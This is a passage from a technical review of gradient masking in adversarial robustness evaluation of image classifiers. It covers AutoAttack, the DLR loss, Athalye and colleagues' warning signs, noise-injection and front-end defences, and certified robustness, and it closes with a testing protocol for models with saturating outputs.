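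A3 passed three checks for masking by Gonçalves and colleagues. More PGD steps and larger budgets each lowered accuracy, and the gradient-free Square Attack did less damage than the white-box attacks. But Gupta and Ajanthan's binarised networks passed the budget check and the k-WTA networks passed the black-box check, even though both relied on masking. A3 has also not been tested against an attack designed for it. One such attack, which would take little compute, is to build adversarial examples with the module off and test them with it on.

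### The best robust accuracy so far

The RobustBench leaderboard measures accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper *RobustBench* also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, so that new defences don't simply adapt to AutoAttack. On 2 April 2026, the best robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, the same as in 2024. The network that achieved it was a WideResNet-94-16, a very large model adversarially trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%.

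The second-place model was the same network with an added operator, MeanSparse, which works alongside the activation functions and suppresses small variations of a feature around its average. MeanSparse seemed to raise robust accuracy to 75.28% under AutoAttack, but Auto-PGD with BPDA lowered that to 73.10%, slightly below the accuracy of the network without the operator.

Even the best network thus fails on more than a quarter of the test images. Xuan and colleagues' high-temperature network kept 94% accuracy under PGD without adversarial training, which by comparison is not a believable robust accuracy.

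## Tests that separate masking from robustness

Some claims of robustness are implausibly high, but more modest ones need testing. The usual tests come from Athalye et al. (2018), who attacked nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the study's term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design.

Six of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients failed completely, with accuracy falling to between 0% and 9% within the perturbation budgets their inventors had chosen. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues count it as partly broken because its underlying idea gives no protection in theory, although imperfections in the real system made the ideal attack fail. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy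 on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, and cascade adversarial training, a variant, kept 15% at 0.015.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed five kinds of behaviour that suggest masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack recomputes the gradient after every step, so it should do at least as well. If it doesn't, it is probably stuck at a local peak of the loss.
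- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the gradients must be leading the attack astray.
- An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds on fewer than 100% of images. Without a limit, the attacker could turn every image into the same grey square.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Even 100,000 random points are a poor search of so many dimensions, so a working gradient attack should have found those examples.
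- A larger budget does not raise the success rate, although it allows more perturbations.

The toy model with its logits multiplied by 100 shows three of these signs. Adversarial examples made on the unscaled model fool it, PGD fails even with an unlimited budget, and its success rate stays at zero as the budget grows. The other two signs are missing. FGSM and PGD fail equally, and random sampling finds no adversarial examples because random perturbations barely change the enlarged logit gap.

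### Passing the list

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case of masking, but other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They tested parametric noise injection (PNI), which adds fresh random noise to a network's weights or activations on every pass and learns how much noise to add. PNI's inventors had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

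Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without PNI on ImageNet images. They then attacked them with ten steps of PGD, first using the gradient from a single draw of the noise and then the average gradient over several draws. The table gives accuracy under perturbations of up to 4/255 for one version of PNI. The ResNet-50 classified images into 100 classes, and the DeiT-S, a transformer, into 1,000.

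| Network | Unaltered | PGD, one draw | PGD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| ResNet-50 with PNI | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S | 65.04% | 27.24% | – |
| DeiT-S with PNI | 68.77% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

In all 16 combinations of network, budget and type of noise, PNI seemed to help under ordinary PGD, but the averaged attack left accuracy below that of the same network without noise. The noise may also have weakened the attack during training, since one would expect training on weaker adversarial examples to produce the higher accuracy on unaltered images and lower robust accuracy.

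PNI could pass the five checks because noise in the gradient slows an attack without stopping it. The attack still improves with more steps or a larger budget, and a white-box attack can still beat transferred examples. Each comparison therefore comes out as expected, even though the measured accuracy under attack is too high. The counterexample is weaker because Popovic and colleagues took the passing result from PNI's inventors and did not report running the checks on their own networks.

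Gomes reports a case without this weakness. A CIFAR-10 network trained normally, except for a limit on the size of its weight updates, kept 54% accuracy under FGSM and 11.5% under PGD at a budget of 8/255. PGD lowered accuracy to 4% at twice the budget and to 0% with no limit on the perturbation, and the gradient-free SPSA attack lowered accuracy less than PGD did. The network showed none of the signs of gradient masking that these attacks check for, yet AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0% at 8/255.

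Gomes proposes a large gap between the results of a reasonable one-step attack and the strongest attack available as another sign of masking. The network has this gap, but so does an ordinary ResNet-18 from the same tests, which kept 43% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. The gap therefore shows that FGSM is too weak to trust, but it doesn't distinguish a failed defence from a network with no defence.

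Papers still use the original list of tests to argue that their own methods don't mask gradients. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) checks that transferred examples reduce accuracy less than white-box attacks do, that iterative attacks are stronger than single-step ones, and that accuracy approaches zero at large perturbation budgets. It treats accuracy of 80% to 90% on transferred examples as a sign that the network has no masked gradients, but poor transfer between the two networks would also produce accuracy that high.

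### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Running a better attack is more informative than checking for more symptoms of masking. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two use Auto-PGD, which starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. It halves the step size when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far. The other two are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradient.

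One version of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss designed to be unaffected by rescaling. Let $z_r$ be the largest logit of any wrong class, and let $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ be the largest and third-largest logits overall. The untargeted form is

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{z_r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The DLR loss is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. For logits of 5, 2 and 0, with the first class correct, the loss is $(2-5)/(5-0) = -0.6$. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives $(200-500)/(500-0)$, which is also −0.6. The gradient at the pixels also stays the same, because the slopes of the logits and the denominator both grow by a factor of 100. The cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero under the same scaling. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the DLR loss either.

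Carlini and Wagner's logit difference also avoids the softmax, but its gradient scales with the logits. This rarely matters to an attack that uses only the gradient's sign. Still, Croce and Hein found models on which the logit difference left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and the logit difference never beat DLR by more than 5 points. The denominator may explain part of DLR's advantage, because it also changes the gradient's direction, favouring points where the top two logits are close together and well above the third.

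DLR needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs four, so it can't help with a two-class film review classifier. It also doesn't undo a tanh placed after the logits. If the logits are 60, −60 and −80, the tanh turns them into 1, −1 and −1, and the DLR loss is −1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the slope of the tanh is exactly zero at all three points, so the gradient is zero. Dividing by the spread of the outputs can't restore the gradient, since the outputs are already as far apart as they can be. The attacker has to apply DLR to the values before the tanh.

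Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published work. Robust accuracy was lower than in the original evaluation for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack overestimated robust accuracy by up to 89 points compared with the best attack on the same model, Square Attack by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59. The targeted DLR attack overestimated it by less than 12 points on every model.

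Even the full AutoAttack suite can miss masking. It left a k-WTA network with 18.50% accuracy, but an attack that averaged the gradient over many nearby points later reduced the accuracy of such networks to almost zero. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences, and that seems the right way to use it.

### Rounding errors and mixed losses

DLR is unaffected by the scale of the logits only in exact arithmetic. If a model added 100 million to every logit, 32-bit numbers of that size would be 8 apart, so rounding would erase the gaps of 3 and 5 in the example above. Computing the last layers in 64-bit arithmetic fixes this case. For a saturated softmax, dividing the logits by the difference between the top two, as Yu and colleagues do, works better because it keeps that difference at 1 whatever the original scale.

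An attacker can also keep the direction of the exact cross-entropy gradient without its tiny size. The loss

$$L' = \log \sum_{i \neq y} e^{z_i} - z_y$$

has the gradient $\sum_{i \neq y} q_i \nabla_x(z_i - z_y)$, where $q_i$ is the share of wrong class $i$ among the wrong classes only. These shares always add up to one. The cross-entropy gradient is the same sum multiplied by $1 - p_y$, which is the factor that rounds to zero. For sign-based attacks, the two losses are therefore identical in exact arithmetic, but $L'$ still works when the softmax is saturated. At very large logits, nearly all the weight goes to the leading wrong class, so $L'$ behaves like the logit difference.

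To make attacks faster, *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) starts Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR. A refined version first spends a few steps pushing each image away from its tenth most likely class. This version lowered an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds, compared with 68.23% for ordinary untargeted DLR. Targeted DLR lowered it to 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds. Starting with DLR and switching to cross-entropy was less effective, leaving accuracy at 69.55%.

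These time savings apply to networks with useful gradients. On a saturated model, the initial cross-entropy steps would have no gradient to follow, so the attack would probably do no better than DLR alone.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates the choice of attacks by starting with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adding the attack and number of steps that improve it most per extra step. The attacks chosen depend on the models used to select them. If all of those models have good gradients, an attack that helps only against masked models will seem to add computation without improving the ensemble.

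The terms of a loss can also interfere with each other. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which combines a review with a testing tool, describes work on "imbalanced gradients", where one term's gradient dominates and pushes the attack in a poor direction. It reports that an attack that splits the margin into its terms beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Rescaling the logits or using higher precision would not fix this problem.

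### What gradient-free attacks can miss

Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it increases the model's loss. It works well when gradients are misleading but the outputs still respond to small changes, which a squeezed model's outputs do not. Randomised models also interfere with the attack, because a change may seem to help only by chance. For these models, Croce and Hein therefore accept a change only if it helps on average over 20 passes.

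Finite differences estimate the gradient from outputs alone. For pixel value $j$, the estimate is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{L(x + \alpha e_j) - L(x - \alpha e_j)}{2\alpha},$$

where $e_j$ changes only that value and $\alpha$ is the size of the change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one full gradient takes 6,144 evaluations. In the toy model with enlarged logits, the computer stores a loss of zero at both points and the estimate is zero as well. Applying the same formula to the logit difference would work. The step size also matters, because a small step may lie entirely on one flat piece of the loss while a large one blurs the detail.

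SPSA has similar limits. Gomes tested Feature Scatter, a published defence, and found 67.5% accuracy under PGD and 67% under SPSA at 8/255. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 39%, which shows that two attacks can agree because both miss many adversarial examples.

Transfer attacks don't use the target model's loss surface, but they miss adversarial examples when the target's decision boundary differs from the source model's, as it did for Raina and colleagues' overconfident text classifiers. Attacks that use only the predicted label are the most independent check on a saturated output, but they need many queries and have to start from an image that the model already gets wrong.

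*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses SPSA to check for masking in kernel machines, which classify an image by its similarity to each training image. It reports that, without adversarial training, these models are sometimes up to 40 points more robust than neural networks on multi-class tasks. However, a Gaussian kernel is almost flat far from the training images, so SPSA could have as little slope to follow as a gradient attack. A label-only attack would be a more independent test.

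### The differentiable front end

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a model that defeats most of these checks. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the front end adversarially for at most one epoch at a tiny learning rate. The front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which carries the image past its layers and normally helps gradients flow.

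They also built random ensembles of three such models, with one model chosen at random to answer each query. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. In the AutoAttack column, the single network was tested with only the suite's gradient attacks, and the ensemble with an attack using averaged gradients followed by Square Attack.

| Network | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack | Square | Finite differences | Bypass |
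|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | – | 1% | 3% | – |
| ResNet-18, front end | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Ensemble | 92% | 2% | – | 76% | 66% | – |
| Ensemble, front ends | 91% | 89% | 70% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

The front end stops only gradient attacks, and random choice within the ensemble stops only gradient-free ones. Without front ends, the ensemble kept 76% accuracy under Square Attack, which is gradient-free, but PGD, which uses gradients, broke it almost completely. A model that combines the two defenses resists both kinds of attack but has almost no real robustness.

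The attack that exposed it works because the front end barely changes the image. Boytsov and colleagues could therefore compute the gradient on the classifier alone, a form of BPDA, and test the resulting images on the full model. The gap between attacks was even larger for an ensemble of classifiers with light adversarial training, which kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% on examples made without the front end.

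Some warning signs of masking were present. Accuracy fell slowly as the budget grew and didn't reach zero even at a budget of 1, which lets every pixel take any value. Square Attack also lowered the accuracy of single models far more than gradient attacks did. But this sign nearly disappeared in the ensemble with adversarial training, where adding Square Attack lowered accuracy only from 92.4% to 90.8%.

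Boytsov and colleagues looked for numerical faults and found none, so rescaling the logits is unlikely to help. It is not clear how the front end learned to distort the gradient. Its training rewarded any change that made PGD fail, and with the classifier frozen, distorting the gradient may have been easier than moving the decision boundary.

### Putting a number on masking

Designing a new attack for every model takes time, so several researchers have looked for quicker measurements. Gomes proposed the average size of the input gradient, among other measures, expecting masked models to have larger gradients because their loss often rises steeply near the image and then falls. That fits models trained on one-step attacks, but a distilled network has almost no gradient, so either a very high or a very low value can be a sign of masking. Gomes also measured the angle between the first gradient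 and the perturbation that PGD finds, which is useful only if PGD finds a good perturbation. Gomes reports that some of the proposed measures track the extent of masking across networks.

Talluri's tool screens models with the first-order stationarity condition, which measures how far an attack is from having converged. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack that has reached $x^k$ from the image $x$, with gradient $g$, the usual formula is

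$$c = \epsilon \|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x,\, g \rangle.$$

A $c$ of zero means that, judging by the gradient, no allowed change would raise the loss further. A high value after many steps suggests an uneven loss surface. But $c$ is also zero when $g$ is zero everywhere, so an attack that never moved looks converged. Anyone using this measure on a saturated model should count zero gradients separately.

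Talluri claims that the screening was right about masking in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models it missed, which matters more when a clean result is meant to reassure. The tool's quick robustness score also ranks models much as AutoAttack does, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81 on a public leaderboard where most models use adversarial training.

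In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD on three small networks trained on pictures of clothing, one normally and two adversarially. In the two adversarially trained networks, the loss rose similarly and the gradient's direction was about equally stable, although their robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the first mistake separated them better. This number would be misleading for a masked model, because an attack without a useful gradient may never cause a mistake.

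*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scores robustness without running attacks. It compares the edges in an image with the edges in its gradient, on the theory that robust models respond to the visible structure of an image. Using ten images per model, the score ranked 14 classifiers in about 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on a single large model. Across 38 models, ranked in four separate groups, it put 83.72% of pairs in the same order as PGD or AutoAttack.

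Agreement with PGD is a poor goal for a test of masking, because PGD would rank a masked model too high. Wang and colleagues treat neither attack as ground truth and suggest using their score as a first stage before fuller testing. If a model's output is saturated, the gradient may contain only zeros and rounding errors, and any edges in it would then mean very little.

### A protocol for saturating and rescaled outputs

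A model with a temperature or a squashing function at the output is easier to test because the part that may be masking gradients is known and can be removed. Suppose a linear model with three classes was trained with a tanh at a temperature of 20 and now runs at a temperature of 1. For one image, the logits before the tanh are 60, −60 and −80, and the first class is correct. Each of the 784 pixels has a weight of plus or minus 1 in the first logit and the opposite weight in the second, while the third logit is constant. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, and no pixel reaches the limits of its range.

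1. Count the zero gradients. Here every entry of the loss gradient is exactly zero, while the gradient of the difference between the first two logits has size 2 at every pixel. The signal therefore disappears after the logits. If the logit gradient were zero as well, the hidden layers would need the same inspection.
2. Attack the values before the squashing function, using a copy without the tanh. Cross-entropy on the copy still fails in this case, because a logit gap of 120 saturates the softmax.
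3. Sweep the temperature over a wide range, such as 0.01 to 10,000 in factors of ten. At 10, the gap becomes 12 and the gradient returns. FGSM then moves the first two logits to −18.4 and 18.4, so the original model outputs −1, 1 and −1 and gets the image wrong. The temperature that works may vary from image to image, so keep every success.
4. Run a strong attack with a scale-free loss on the copy. The DLR loss starts at $-120/140$, about −0.86, and its gradient has the correct sign for every pixel. Use restarts and several target classes on real networks, and average the gradient over many draws if the model is random.
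5. Run gradient-free attacks. Use Square Attack on the logits instead of the tanh outputs, and add a label-only attack and examples from an ordinary network with the same architecture.
6. Enlarge the budget. The repaired attack starts to succeed at $120/1568$, about 0.077, while the attack on the tanh outputs fails at every budget. On real data, plot accuracy up to a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image grey. If accuracy is still above chance there, the attack isn't working.

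Evaluators should test every altered image on the original model, with its squashing function and normal temperature, and count an image as broken if any attack succeeded. They should report the results before and after the repairs, since the difference measures how much of the apparent robustness came from the output layer. A small difference doesn't rule out masking elsewhere, as the label-smoothed network showed.

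### What a failed attack leaves unproved

If every attack in the protocol fails on an image, an adversarial example may still exist within the perturbation budget. More steps and restarts make this less likely when the loss surface is well-behaved, but no number of failed attacks proves that no adversarial example exists. Boytsov and colleagues' ensemble would have passed many evaluations by researchers who did not think to bypass its front end.

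A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. For the linear model above, a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can shrink the leading gap by at most $1568\,\epsilon$, so the answer cannot change when $\epsilon$ is below 0.077. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both the gap and this bound by 100, so the threshold stays the same. For a deep network, a verifier can track the range of values each unit could take and check that the correct logit always stays the largest. This check does not use the loss gradient, so masking cannot inflate the result.

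Croce and Hein's tests include an MNIST model with such a certificate. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the proof covers 93.32% of test images and 93.96% withstood AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy lies between those two numbers. Square Attack did better on this model than any of the gradient attacks, which is one of the five warning signs. The gradient attacks had indeed missed some adversarial examples, but the certificate shows that they missed very few.

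Certificates are harder to get for larger problems. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. A loose bound may also fail to certify a safe image, which is then neither proved safe nor broken by an attack. A proof applies only to the stated norm and budget, and it depends on correct software. Talluri cites a benchmark that found bugs in three established verifiers. A proof about exact logits also does not cover a deployed model whose tanh rounds two of them to the same value.
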